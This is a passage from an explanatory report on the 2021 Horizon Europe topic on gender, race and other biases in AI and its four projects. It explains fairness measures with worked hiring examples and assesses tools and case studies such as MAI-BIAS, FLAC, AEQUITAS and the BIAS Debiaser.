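# Tackling gender, race and other biases in AI: the 2021 Horizon Europe call, its projects and what followed

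## What the call asked for, what it funded and how bias is measured

In 2021, the European Commission opened a research topic called "Tackling gender, race and other biases in AI" (HORIZON-CL4-2021-HUMAN-01-24) to applicants. Four projects won grants: MAMMOth, AEQUITAS, BIAS and FINDHR. Over the next three to four years, their teams worked on methods for finding and reducing bias in AI systems, mainly in hiring, but also in lending, health care and identity checks.

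Bias here means that an AI system systematically treats or serves some groups of people differently from others because of its data, its algorithm or how people interpret its results. A recruitment tool that ranks women below equally qualified men is biased, and so is a face-matching program that fails more often on people with dark skin. Sex and ethnic origin are protected attributes, meaning personal characteristics on which unequal treatment is legally or ethically suspect.

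Horizon Europe is the EU's research funding programme for 2021 to 2027, and its Cluster 4 funds work on digital technology, industry and space. The topic offered "research and innovation actions", collaborative projects to develop new knowledge or technology, which the EU funds at 100%, as the European Commission (2024) noted in a reply to its auditors. Projects had to reach at least level 5 to 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale by the time they ended. At level 5, developers have validated a technology in conditions close to real use, and at level 6 they have demonstrated it in such conditions, so the Commission was paying for working prototypes rather than finished products.

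### The problem as the Commission posed it

The Commission's premise was that bias in AI deepens existing inequalities in the labour market, education, online advertising, social media, taxation and the justice system. It set out the call's scope in *Tackling gender, race and other biases in AI (RIA)*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, and named three places where bias can arise.

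Bias can come from the training data. If a firm hired few women in the past, most successful applicants in its records are men, and a model trained on those records will tend to prefer men. The algorithm can also introduce bias. A program that minimises its average error will fit the largest group best, because that group contributes most to the average. Bias can also enter when people interpret the results, for instance when a recruiter treats a score as a measure of ability although it only predicts whom earlier managers would have invited to interview.

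The Commission asked for work on recommender and personalisation systems, algorithmic decision-making, and surveillance software, including facial recognition. A proposal could cover one or more of these but had to name a use in society. The uses the Commission listed included employment, advertising, access to health care, fraud detection and online hate speech.

It also stated four expected outcomes, which Ideal-ist's *Tackling gender, race and other biases in AI (RIA)* reproduces in full:

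- industry should have, and use, more AI that is unbiased or prevents bias;
- AI should improve digital equality and social inclusion for women and girls and for other groups at risk of discrimination, such as ethnic minorities and LGBTIQ people;
- more people from underrepresented groups should take part in designing, developing, training and deploying AI;
- the tech industry and the scientific community should know more about trustworthy AI.

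Only the outcome about unbiased AI in industry concerns how systems in general behave. The outcome about inclusion is more ambitious, because a system can treat everyone alike without increasing equality.

Applicants had to develop algorithms that evaluate and address bias by gender, race, age, disability, social disadvantage and LGBTIQ identity. They also had to design standard processes for assessing a system's trustworthiness, which might include tests on various subgroups, and build a recommender or decision system with less bias in their chosen use. Training was compulsory, and the Commission wanted it to reach AI practitioners as a whole, not only those who already cared about the subject. Every project had to involve marginalised groups in design and development, and track its progress with qualitative and quantitative indicators.

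The Commission asked for "different types of bias measures" without choosing one or setting a threshold, so two teams could each report success on measures that disagree. The stated goal is also inconsistent. Some passages ask applicants to "reduce" or mitigate bias, while others ask them to support the deployment of "bias-free" AI. Some of the winners used the stronger phrase. For example, the AEQUITAS team promised methods for designing new "bias-free systems" in its project description on CORDIS, *Experimentation playground to assess and repair bias on AI*. The mathematics of the measures, set out below, makes that promise hard to keep in general.

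The call closed on 21 October 2021, thirteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Commission's list of systems does not include language models, which are AI models trained on large amounts of text to produce or score text. The projects began on or around 1 November 2022, a few weeks before the release, so their teams had planned their work for a field that changed almost immediately after they started.

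### Twenty-four proposals and four grants

Twenty-four consortia applied for an indicative 10 million euros. Only one of the call's 24 topics, on robust and transparent AI, drew more proposals, and its budget was 36 million. Four of the 24 proposals on bias were funded, a success rate of 17%. For the whole call, Business Finland's *call specific success rates* (2025) lists 46 funded proposals out of 193, or 24%. This comparison may slightly understate the bias topic's relative success, because its 24 proposals may include some that the Commission ruled out on formal grounds, while the 193 excludes them. According to Ideal-ist, 137 proposals in the whole call scored above the threshold and about two thirds of those were not funded, so quality was not the main limit.

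This topic funded MAMMOth, AEQUITAS, BIAS and FINDHR, though some lists of the winners omit FINDHR. WIDE+, a women's rights network and FINDHR partner, names the topic as the source of the project's funding. Crowdhelix's *Registrations open for the AI Fairness Cluster Inaugural Conference* presents all four projects as members of one cluster, with more than 50 institutions between them.

AEQUITAS, led by the University of Bologna, received 3,493,992 euros from the EU, according to the university's *AEQUITAS* page. MAMMOth, coordinated by the Centre for Research and Technology Hellas in Thessaloniki, received 3,392,476 euros from the EU, according to the University of Bologna's *MAMMOth* page. Sources differ on the figure for BIAS, led by the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). Ufuk Avrupa, the Turkish information service for Horizon Europe, puts the total budget at 3,796,065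 euros, whereas NTNU announced a grant of 4.7 million. Part of the gap may reflect the difference between the project's cost and the EU's contribution. For NTNU's own share, CORDIS's *Mitigating Diversity Biases of AI in the Labor Market* lists a cost of 1.41 million euros and an EU contribution of 1.11 million.

Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona coordinated FINDHR, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation*. The Commission expected to pay 3 to 3.5 million euros per project, as URJC's *HORIZON-CL4-2021-HUMAN-01-24* (2021) records. If FINDHR's grant fell in that range and the lower figure for BIAS is right, the four projects together cost 13.7 to 14.2 million. Even if BIAS and FINDHR each received 3 million, the total would be 12.9 million, well above the indicative budget of 10 million. That budget would have paid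 for three projects of this size, so the Commission evidently found money for a fourth.

AEQUITAS and MAMMOth ran from 1 November 2022 to 31 October 2025. AI-on-Demand's *FINDHR* gives the same dates for FINDHR, but *Project “FINDHR* (2022), from project partner AlgorithmWatch, gives January 2026 as the end date. BIAS was due to end on 31 October 2026. It started on 1 November 2022 according to BFH's *BIAS*, or a month earlier according to Ufuk Avrupa.

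The table compares the uses that each team chose with the three kinds of system in the call. It draws on the CORDIS entries for AEQUITAS, MAMMOth (*Multi-Attribute, Multimodal Bias Mitigation in AI Systems*), BIAS (*Mitigating AL-based biased models in the labour market*) and FINDHR (*Dealing with discrimination in algorithmic hiring*).

| Project | Recommenders and rankings | Algorithmic decisions | Surveillance software |
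|---|---|---|---|
| MAMMOth | Ranking of scholars in academic search | Credit scoring | Face verification for identity checks only |
| AEQUITAS | None named | Health care, human resources, disadvantaged groups | None |
| BIAS | None named | Screening of job applications | None |
| FINDHR | Ranking of job candidates | Hiring | None |

None of the four teams chose surveillance in the ordinary sense as a test case. MAMMOth's face verification confirms that a customer opening an account online is the person on the identity document, and the customer knows about the check and cooperates. A surveillance camera that searches a crowd for a wanted face checks many people at once without their consent, and its mistakes can lead to a police stop. The BIAS team mentioned software that monitors workers for infractions, but only as background; its test case was recruitment. No team chose advertising, fraud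 detection or online hate speech either, while three of the four projects worked on hiring. The rules allowed this because applicants picked their own uses, but it left surveillance, one of the Commission's three kinds of system, almost untouched.

The European Court of Auditors, which examines how the EU spends its money, published a special report on the Commission's AI policy in May 2024. It found that the Commission had no proper system for monitoring how AI investments perform and had to do more to get the results of EU-funded AI research used. Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) highlighted the lack of checks on projects after they had ended. These findings concern AI funding in general. The four bias projects were only halfway through when the report came out, so the auditors could not have judged their results.

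The European Commission replied that it would do better under Horizon Europe, where it intends to collect data from grant holders after their projects end and to assess the results of the first wave of grants from 2025–2026. Grant holders must also use a public platform to report any results they have not put to use one year after the grant ends. For AEQUITAS and MAMMOth, that date fell at the end of October 2026. The auditors also described the AI-on-demand platform, where the Commission wanted all four teams to publish their tools, as slow to get started. The Commission answered that the platform already offered more than 193,000 items, though that count is a poor measure of how many people use them.

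### Three measures of bias

Measuring whether a system is biased, or less biased than before, requires choosing a quantity and comparing it between groups. Let D = 1 mean a favourable decision, such as an invitation to interview, let A be the person's group, and let Y = 1 mean the person is in fact qualified. Then P(D = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that receives the favourable decision.

Demographic parity holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

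P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

Conditional demographic parity asks for the same rate only among people who are alike in a stated legitimate factor L, such as occupation, and it must hold for every value l of that factor:

P(D = 1 | A = a, L = l) = P(D = 1 | A = b, L = l)

Equal opportunity holds when qualified people receive the favourable decision at the same rate in each group:

P(D = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = P(D = 1 | A = b, Y = 1)

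Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A perfect tool picks all 90 qualified people and nobody else. It meets equal opportunity, because it picks 100% of the qualified people in both groups, but fails demographic parity, because it picks 60% of the men and 30% of the women. If the employer insists on 45 of each, with qualified people picked first, the tool meets demographic parity but fails equal opportunity, because it picks 75% of the qualified men (45 of 60) and all 30 qualified women. The other 15 women it picks are not qualified.

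The conflict is general, and a line of algebra shows where it comes from. Let q be the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of its qualified members whom the tool picks, and f the share of its unqualified members whom it picks. The group's overall selection rate is tq + f(1 − q). If t and f are the same for men and women, the gap between their selection rates is

(t − f) × (q for men − q for women)

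The gap vanishes only if the groups have equal qualification rates or if t equals f, in which case the tool is as likely to pick an unqualified person as a qualified one.

Equal opportunity by itself fixes only t, so it can hold together with demographic parity. With the same 90 places, a tool could pick 42 qualified and 3 unqualified men, and 21 qualified and 24 unqualified women. It would then select 45% of each group and 70% of the qualified people in each. But only 63 of the 90 places would go to qualified people, compared with 75 under the quota with qualified people first and 90 with the perfect tool. Nine qualified women would lose out to unqualified ones.

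Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro defined equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related impossibility result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), and Alexandra Chouldechova published another in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). The background was a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Such a score cannot both correspond to the same risk in every group and produce equal error rates across groups, unless the groups reoffend at equal rates or the prediction is perfect. Even perfect prediction does not guarantee demographic parity, since the tool in the hiring example makes no mistakes and selection rates still differ by 30 percentage points.

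The choice of measure depends largely on how far one trusts the label "qualified". Equal opportunity takes qualification into account, but it relies on somebody's record of who is qualified. Suppose that 45 of the 100 women could do the job well, but past managers, out of prejudice, rated only 30 of them as suitable. A tool that picks exactly those 30 selects 100% of the women recorded as qualified but misses a third of those who actually are. Demographic parity doesn't need the label and would reveal the low selection rate, but it can't show whether a gap comes from prejudice or from a real difference in, say, training or experience.

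Conditional demographic parity is a compromise, and whether it reveals discrimination depends on which factor is held constant. For example, an employer might have two kinds of post. For an office job, 80 women and 20 men apply and the employer accepts 10% of each sex. For a technical job, 20 women and 80 men apply and it accepts 50% of each. Overall it accepts 18 of the 100 women and 42 of the 100 men, although the rates are equal within each occupation. The overall gap is no evidence against the employer's selection tool if the applicants chose freely between the jobs, but if recruiters had steered women away from the technical job, holding occupation constant would hide the discrimination.

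### Bias at the intersection of groups

Intersectional bias is bias against people with a particular combination of protected attributes, and an auditor who checks each attribute separately may miss it. The table shows how many applicants were selected from each of four groups of 50.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic majority | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Ethnic minority | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
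| Both groups | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The selection rate is 50% for both men and women, and for both the majority and the minority, so demographic parity holds by sex and by ethnicity. But the rate is 60% for majority men and minority women, and 40% for majority women and minority men. Only a test on the four subgroups shows this difference, so the Commission was right to be interested in such tests.

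Such tests soon have too few people in each subgroup to give reliable results. The Commission's note on intersectionality named eight characteristics: gender, race, sexual orientation, ability, ethnicity, socio-economic background, age and religion. Even with two values for each, there are 2⁸ = 256 subgroups, and 10,000 applicants would leave an average of 39 in each. In a group of 39 with a true selection rate of 50%, chance alone can easily produce an observed rate anywhere between about 34% and 66%, so the gap between 60% and 40% in the table would be hard to distinguish from noise. To run the test, an auditor also has to know each applicant's ethnicity or sexual orientation, the kind of information that EU data protection law restricts most strictly.

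### Where mitigation can act

Mitigation means reducing bias by changing a system's data, training or output. Engineers call these approaches pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. In CORDIS's *Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation*, FINDHR's team used these terms for its auditing framework.

Changing the data can be as simple as giving some records more weight. In the hiring example, 90 of the 200 applicants are qualified, so if sex and qualification were unrelated, we would expect 45 qualified people of each sex. Instead, there are 30 qualified women and 60 qualified men. A developer can count each qualified woman 1.5 times and each qualified man 0.75 times, adjust the unqualified applicants in the same way, and train the model on the weighted data, where sex and qualification are no longer linked. Deleting the column for sex is a weaker remedy,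 because a model can often infer sex from other details, such as a career break or the name of a school.

At the training stage, the developer can change the quantity that training minimises. This is normally the prediction error, but the developer can add λ times the gap between groups on the chosen measure, where λ is a number the developer sets. At λ = 0 the gap has no effect on training. As λ grows, the gap shrinks but the model becomes less accurate. This method requires access to the training process, which companies that buy their recruitment software from a supplier rarely have.

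Such a company can still change the output by using a different cut-off score for each group or by re-ordering a list of candidates. The move from 60 men and 30 women to 45 of each was one such correction. This method works on any system that produces scores, but the company needs to know each person's group when it makes the decision. It also has to treat two people with the same score differently because of their sex, which can be unlawful. Correcting the output does not determine how recruiters use it, so it cannot prevent bias in the interpretation of results, one of the Commission's three sources of bias.

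## General tools for finding and reducing bias: MAMMOth and AEQUITAS

MAMMOth and AEQUITAS both produced tools that banks, hospitals and employers could use. MAMMOth's team worked mainly on datasets and models, while the AEQUITAS team also studied the people and procedures around them.

### MAMMOth's toolkit

MAI-BIAS is MAMMOth's open-source toolkit for checking datasets and trained models for bias. The user first loads a dataset, either their own or a public one common in fairness research, and then loads a model. MAMMOth's catalogue of modules supports a wide range of model formats. The user then chooses an analysis, names the sensitive attributes and reads a report in the browser. The report contains a verdict and, for experts, the calculations behind it.

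MAMMOth's sample report *2 types of bias* (2026) took education and marital status as the sensitive attributes and flagged two measures. In lending terms, the first compares what share of the people who would default get a loan in each group, and the second compares what share of each group's borrowers go on to default. A group with many risky applicants can have a normal result on the first measure and a bad one on the second, so a bank would need to know which one it had failed.

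Other analyses are much broader. One compares intersections of attributes in pairs and explores hundreds of potential biases, some of which will appear by chance in small groups. The developers set a default threshold for bias after consulting stakeholders, but they tell users to adjust it for each new setting. In MAMMOth's *Fairness Analysis Examples* they also caution against "fairness-washing", or using such a report to make a system look fairer than it is. A company that picks the measure, the threshold and the attributes can often produce a result that shows no bias.

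MAI-BIAS mostly diagnoses bias. *MMM-fair* (Swati and Panagiotou, 2025) describes the project's second toolkit, which trains new models. One run produces many candidate models, and the program plots those that no other candidate beats on both accuracy and fairness. The user then has to choose one from the plot, which at least makes the trade-off visible. The toolkit handles only tabular data, and its developers had not yet run their planned usability studies.

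### Training an image model to ignore sex or race

An image model turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, and makes its decision from that list. If a model is trained to detect heavy make-up and nearly all the made-up faces in its training data are women's, it can do well by recognising women instead. *FLAC* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to remove a protected attribute, such as sex, from the representation without needing to know the sex of each person in the training data.

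They first train a second network, on a different dataset that does record sex, to represent faces of the same sex as similar. The main model then learns from small batches, usually of 128 images. In each batch, the program picks out two kinds of pair: faces with the same make-up label but apparently different sex, and faces with different labels but apparently the same sex. Ordinary training tends to place the first kind too far apart and the second too close together.

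The similarity of two representations a and b is

K(a, b) = 1 / (1 + ‖a − b‖)

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between them. Identical representations score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they move apart. Training minimises

L = L_task + α × L_FLAC

where L_task is the usual prediction error and α is a weight that the developer sets. L_FLAC shrinks as the main model comes to treat the selected pairs in the opposite way to the second network. A woman and a man who both wear make-up move closer together, while two women move apart if only one of them wears it.

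Sarridis and colleagues prove that the representation carries no information about the protected attribute if both parts of L reach zero, under assumptions that include a nearly perfect second network. Both parts never reach zero in real training, so the tests matter more than the proof. In one test, the training images showed handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, and the colour matched the digit 99.9% of the time. An ordinary model learned the colours and recognised only 11.8% of digits in images with random colours, barely better than guessing. FLAC reached 94.1%, but only 28.2% when the researchers applied the penalty to all pairs instead of the selected ones.

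The table shows four tests on faces. Counter-examples are images that break the pattern in the training data, such as women without heavy make-up. The paper does not list the accuracy on typical images, but it can be calculated because the balanced tests contain equal numbers of counter-examples and typical images.

| Task and protected attribute | Training | Counter-examples | Balanced test | Typical images (calculated) |
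|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy make-up; sex | Ordinary | 55.2% | 76.0% | 97% |
| | FLAC | 79.1% | 85.4% | 92% |
| Blond hair; sex | Ordinary | 59.0% | 79.0% | 99% |
| | FLAC | 87.6% | 90.1% | 93% |
| Sex; race | Ordinary | 79.1% | 87.4% | 96% |
| | FLAC | 90.2% | 90.9% | 92% |
| Sex; age | Ordinary | 46.5% | 72.3% | 98% |
| | FLAC | 81.1% | 78.7% | 76% |

FLAC helped most where ordinary training did worst. On make-up, it also beat the best rival method that did use the sex labels, which classified 63.5% of counter-examples correctly. But the last column shows that FLAC was less accurate on images that fit the pattern, and much less accurate in the test on age. If nine images in ten fit the pattern, ordinary training would detect make-up correctly about 93% of the time and FLAC about 90%, so a company that looked only at overall accuracy would choose the biased model.

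FLAC also needs at least some counter-examples in the training data. It handles only one source of bias at a time, so it does not by itself provide the multi-attribute bias mitigation that MAMMOth is named for.

### Face verification at IDnow

IDnow, which sells software for online identity checks, was MAMMOth's industry partner for face verification. The software compares a customer's selfie with the photo on an identity document. IDnow's *MAMMOth project delivers breakthrough results in addressing bias in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives two reasons why the comparison works less well for people with dark skin. Public training datasets contain too few of their faces, and the authorities that issue documents often adjust the colours of ID photos. If the adjustment is poorly suited to dark skin, the photo may no longer look much like the selfie.

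IDnow's remedy was style transfer, which gives one image the look of another while keeping its content. It used the technique to add variety to its training images, so that its model would handle such differences better. *Designing and Generating Diverse, Equitable Face Image Datasets for Face Verification Tasks* (2025) illustrates style transfer with artificial portraits placed on a blue background and filtered to resemble a real ID photo.

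The company reports that verification accuracy rose by 8% with only a quarter of the original training data, and that the accuracy gap between people with lighter and darker skin shrank by more than half. The improved model from this pilot has been in the company's product since March 2025.

The figures are hard to interpret, however, because IDnow published no absolute error rates. Halving a gap could mean going from ten percentage points to five or from 0.4 to 0.2. An 8% rise from 90% could mean 97.2% or 98%, depending on whether the company meant per cent or percentage points. IDnow also doesn't separate false non-matches, which lock out genuine customers, from false matches, which let impostors through. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. There is also no separate result for dark-skinned women.

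As evidence of the problem, IDnow cites error rates of 0.8% for light-skinned men and 34.7% for dark-skinned women. These figures come from Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018, listed in Data Responsibly 2025), which tested programs that label a face as male or female. That is a different task from matching two photos, and the products tested are long out of date.

Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are a better comparison because they cover matching and report both false matches and false non-matches. In 2019, NIST found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates differed much less. Those figures are also too old to describe current software, but they show why a single accuracy figure is not enough. IDnow describes its problem as selfies that fail to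 match, which are false non-matches, but NIST found the larger gaps in false matches.

### A measure that takes wealth into account

MAMMOth's researchers also questioned the fairness measures. In *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act*, Roy and Papadopoulos (2025) used Adult, a standard dataset of American census records, and treated a prediction that someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year as the favourable decision. They trained a model to meet conditional demographic parity by sex within each occupation. The model came close, giving favourable decisions to about 28% of men and 24% of women.

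Then they split the same people by wealth, using capital gains as a stand-in. Among the top 5%, the model favoured 89.80% of men and 85.85% of women. Among everyone else, it favoured 23.74% of men and 21.94% of women. The rates for men and women were close, but the gap between the wealthy and the rest was still more than 60 percentage points.

How unfair this is depends on what the prediction is used for. People with large capital gains may well have high incomes, so a model that predicts income should favour them. The finding matters more if a bank uses the prediction to decide who gets loans or other opportunities, because people who already have advantages would then gain more.

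The proposed measure, Socio-Economic Parity, has three conditions. People outside the wealthy group should receive favourable decisions at the overall rate, whatever their sex. Those among them who make more effort should do at least as well as those who make less. And the wealthy should not benefit from mistaken favourable decisions more often than hard-working people without wealth. For cases where nobody can measure effort, Roy and Papadopoulos offer a simpler version:

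|P(D = 1) − P(D = 1 | not wealthy, A = a)| ≤ ε for every group a

Here ε is the largest gap the developer will tolerate. The simple version has a weakness, because the wealthy are only 5% of the population and barely affect the overall rate. A gap of 65 points between them and everyone else adds only 0.05 × 65, or about 3 points, to the quantity on the left, so the model above would pass with a tolerance of 5 points.

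The full measure needs an indicator of effort, for which the study used weekly working hours. When the study applied a stricter version within each occupation, the model gave the favourable decision to 56.44% of women who were not wealthy but worked longer than average, up from 34.98%. It did so largely by making mistakes in their favour. Of the women in this group who did not earn over 50,000 dollars, 47.09% received the favourable decision.

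Working hours are a poor measure of effort. A parent caring for small children, or someone whose disability limits them to part-time work, may try as hard as anyone and still fall below the average. Since women do more unpaid care, the measure could penalise many of the people it should help. Roy and Papadopoulos say in a footnote that hours are only an example, not necessarily their own view, and that a user could substitute another measure. But any substitute would also require deciding what counts as effort. They tested the idea only on the Adult dataset.

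### How AEQUITAS works

The AEQUITAS method starts with a system called FairBridge, which asks an organisation what its AI is for, whom it affects and which attributes are sensitive. Each answer determines the next question, and FairBridge uses the answers to suggest fairness measures and mitigation methods. The questions cover an AI system from its first plans to its periodic re-evaluation after launch, and the team's "Zero-Question" is whether to use AI at all.

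The second part is the Information Flow Model, a map of how information travels through a decision. According to AEQUITAS's documentation, the map consists of sources of information, such as a CV, and channels that transform it, such as a ranking program or an interview. It represents human judgements and algorithms in the same way. An analyst can use it to trace where a bias starts, whether a later step blocks it and whom it ultimately affects.

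Users test a system in software called the Experimenter. They upload data, set up a model and calculate fairness measures before and after mitigation, and the program documents each step. A generator can produce artificial datasets, including deliberately unbalanced ones for stress tests. According to CORDIS, organisations can install a prototype on their own machines, so a hospital would not need to send patient records elsewhere.

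### Recruitment at Adecco and Akkodis

AEQUITAS tried its methods on six cases, two in recruitment and one each in child protection, education, skin disease and the reading of heart signals. One recruitment case concerned a program that the staffing company Adecco uses to rank candidates for a vacancy. Mapping the process revealed a rule that lowers a candidate's score the further they live from the employer. This disadvantages people in remote areas and, AEQUITAS notes, may also deepen socio-economic or ethnic inequality.

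Other problems came from how recruiters worked. The software removed gendered wording from job descriptions, but recruiters also relied on their own understanding of what the client wanted, which the software didn't filter. The software ignored career gaps, which often indicate that a candidate is a woman, but recruiters tended to infer seniority from age. They also couldn't see the partial scores behind the ranking, so they were unlikely to notice the distance rule. AEQUITAS recommended removing or redesigning the rule and showing recruiters the partial scores.

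The team then compared three mitigation methods on Adecco's data. Adversarial debiasing worked best. It trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from the first model's results, and trains the first to make accurate predictions that don't reveal it. In a separate experiment on CV screening with a language model, neutralising gendered words narrowed the gaps but didn't close them.

Akkodis, an engineering company, supplied a dataset of 21,377 entries with 40 columns from its hiring in Italy between 2019 and 2023. Each entry covers one step of a candidate's progress, so an analyst can look for the stage at which a group falls behind. AEQUITAS considered country of origin one of the attributes most exposed to recruiters' prejudice. But the dataset's makers removed the citizenship column because it could have revealed who the candidates were, and this made discrimination by country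 of origin harder to detect.

### A decision not to predict child neglect

In the child protection case, the team planned to help hospital doctors recognise abuse and neglect without bias against ethnic minorities or poor families. It asked its Zero-Question early and found the hospital's data too limited and too sensitive for a model that would predict which children were at risk. Instead, it used language models to extract rules from clinical manuals, and experts checked the results. This produced a checklist of five questions for emergency doctors, such as whether the explanation fits the injury and whether the family delayed seeking care.

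Evaluators applied the checklist by hand to 35 past cases, 17 of them confirmed abuse or neglect. It caught all 17 and wrongly flagged two of the other 18 children. AEQUITAS reports an accuracy of about 89%, but two errors in 35 cases gives 94%. The 89% figure matches the precision, the share of flagged children who were real cases (17 of 19).

Precision would be far lower in an ordinary emergency department, where abuse is much rarer than in this sample. Suppose 10 of 1,000 children are victims. If the checklist caught all 10 and wrongly flagged the others at the test's rate of 2 in 18, it would flag 110 children who weren't victims, and only one flag in twelve would be correct. A perfect score on 17 cases also doesn't rule out misses, since a checklist that misses 16% of victims would still catch all 17 about one time in twenty.

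The team also had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, answer the five questions from the records of more than 21,000 admissions. It found most of the known cases but produced around 5% false positives. If that is a share of all admissions, the model wrongly flagged about 1,000 children. These figures support the team's conclusion that full automation was unsuitable.

Choosing not to predict was probably the most important fairness decision in the six cases. But the published results don't compare error rates by ethnicity or income, although those biases were the reason for the project. One of the five questions is about signs such as poor hygiene and malnutrition, which can result from poverty as well as neglect, so the checklist could still be biased.

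### Synthetic data and the cost of fairness

When a dataset contains too few people from a minority, a developer can generate artificial examples. AEQUITAS did this for dermatology, where most available images show light skin, and reports smaller gaps between groups. But in stress tests, the gains levelled off once the minority made up less than about 5% of the dataset, according to AEQUITAS's *Use Cases Overview*. A generator learns from real examples, so it can add little new information when there are too few of them.

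Intersectional groups reach that limit quickly. If two attributes are unrelated and each describes 20% of the people in a dataset, only 4% have both. An organisation in that position needs to collect more real data, which is slower and more expensive.

AEQUITAS also concludes that "fairness is achievable without compromising performance", but its own case reports support a weaker claim. At Adecco, accuracy and precision "remained stable" after adversarial debiasing, though the write-up doesn't give the size of any change. Performance fell when minority groups became very small. In the CV experiment, mitigation reduced disparities "without entirely harming utility", which suggests some loss of utility.

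MAMMOth's developers are more cautious. They argue that no model can offset extreme bias in the data without losing some accuracy or another benefit, and the FLAC results fit that view. On this evidence, the loss is often small when the data are reasonably balanced and grows as they become less balanced. But where past recruiters' prejudice has shaped the records, a drop in measured accuracy need not mean worse decisions.

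### Who uses the results

According to CORDIS, EU-level guidance for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under a regulator's supervision, builds on AEQUITAS's methods. The Italian AI Factory, a publicly backed initiative, is adopting them to test AI products before they go on sale. In October 2025, the project team at the University of Bologna and its partners said that all the companies in the consortium had committed to using AEQUITAS internally.

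The university of the German armed forces in Munich (UniBw, 2025) reports that MAMMOth held more than 30 workshops and reached over 12,000 organisations. IDnow, whose new model is the clearest case of a changed product, plans to use MAI-BIAS to test new models before release. These are mostly plans and outreach figures, and neither project has reported how many systems outside its own consortium have been checked with its tools.

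### The objection that debiasing leaves power untouched

People who try to remove bias from a system have usually accepted that the system should exist. Police can still use face recognition to track everyone even if it works equally well for all groups, and an employer still decides what counts as merit even if job applicants are ranked fairly. *Beyond Debiasing* (2021), a report by the civil rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi), made this case and warned that technical fixes leave social problems to the companies that build the technology.

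Some MAMMOth researchers share the concern. The project's publications listed on CORDIS include *Negotiating AI fairness: a call for rebalancing power relations*, a 2025 article by Marta Gibin, Emmanouil Krasanakis and Kęstutis Grumodas.

Both projects concede much of this. AEQUITAS describes purely technical approaches as reductionist in its documentation, and MAMMOth warns users in its sample reports, "Do not over-rely on technical justification". According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, MAMMOth involved migrants, people with disabilities and the LGBTIQ community in setting its research agenda. The best answer to the objection is the child protection case, where the team questioned the system's purpose and changed it.

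But consulting people does not by itself give them a say in the decision. FairBridge's questions are answered by "business users", the managers responsible for the AI system. Their answers should take account of job applicants or welfare recipients, who do not answer for themselves. In the Adecco case, a trade union representative and a human rights activist reviewed the map and challenged its neutral definition of bias. AEQUITAS could advise Adecco to drop the distance rule, but only Adecco could drop it, and the case report doesn't record that it did.

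## Bias in hiring: the BIAS and FINDHR projects and recent tests

BIAS and FINDHR concentrated on hiring. Hiring usually takes several steps, and bias can enter at each. The wording of an advert can discourage some people from applying, and *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (2024) notes that employers now use language models to write adverts. Recruiters also search databases for suitable people who haven't applied. If they have mostly clicked on men for engineering jobs, a search tool that learns from clicks will show them more men. A ranking program may then sort the CVs before a recruiter decides whom to interview.

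Small gaps compound over the steps of a hiring process. If women pass each of three steps at 80% of the men's rate, they pass all three at about half the men's rate (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). An employer that checks only its ranking program could miss most of this gap.

### The Debiaser

The BIAS team's main product is the Debiaser, a prototype that looks for bias in job descriptions, CVs and the output of language models. The tool also shows users where and how the bias occurs, according to SwissCore's *Fighting Bias in AI Tools for Recruitment*. One part detects stereotypes in text and in the models that process it. The other uses case-based reasoning, which judges an application by comparing it with similar earlier ones. *The Technical Setup of the BIAS Project* (Abouzeid, Kurpicz-Briki and Datta, 2025) presents this combination as a way to make recruitment tools more transparent and fair.

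If a new applicant for an accounting job most resembles five earlier applicants, and the employer interviewed four of them, a case-based program would recommend an interview. It could also show the recruiter the five files, which are easier to question than a bare score. But the program also repeats any prejudice in the earlier decisions. Its recommendation depends heavily on how it measures similarity. If it treats career breaks as important, it will compare a mother returning to work with other people who took breaks, and the employer may have rejected them for that reason.

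### A test for stereotypes

The team's paper *The BIAS Detection Framework* (Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues, 2024) describes open-source software that runs four tests for stereotypes. The oldest, the Word Embedding Association Test, examines word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. If the texts used to create the embeddings often describe men as executives, "man" and "executive" will have similar lists.

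To test for a link between men and careers, the user supplies a list of male words, a list of female words, a list of career words and a list of family words. The program measures how close two words are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For each male or female word w it calculates

s(w) = average cosine with the career words − average cosine with the family words

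The table shows invented values for four words.

| Word | Career words | Family words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| male | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| woman | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| female | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

The average of s is 0.15 for the male words and −0.15 for the female words, a difference of 0.30. The program divides this by the standard deviation of all four values, about 0.16, and gets an effect size of 1.9. The maximum is 2, so the stereotype looks very strong. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the program splits the same words into two groups in every other possible way and checks how often the difference is larger. Real tests need longer lists, because four words allow only six splits and even the most extreme result would come up by chance one time in six.

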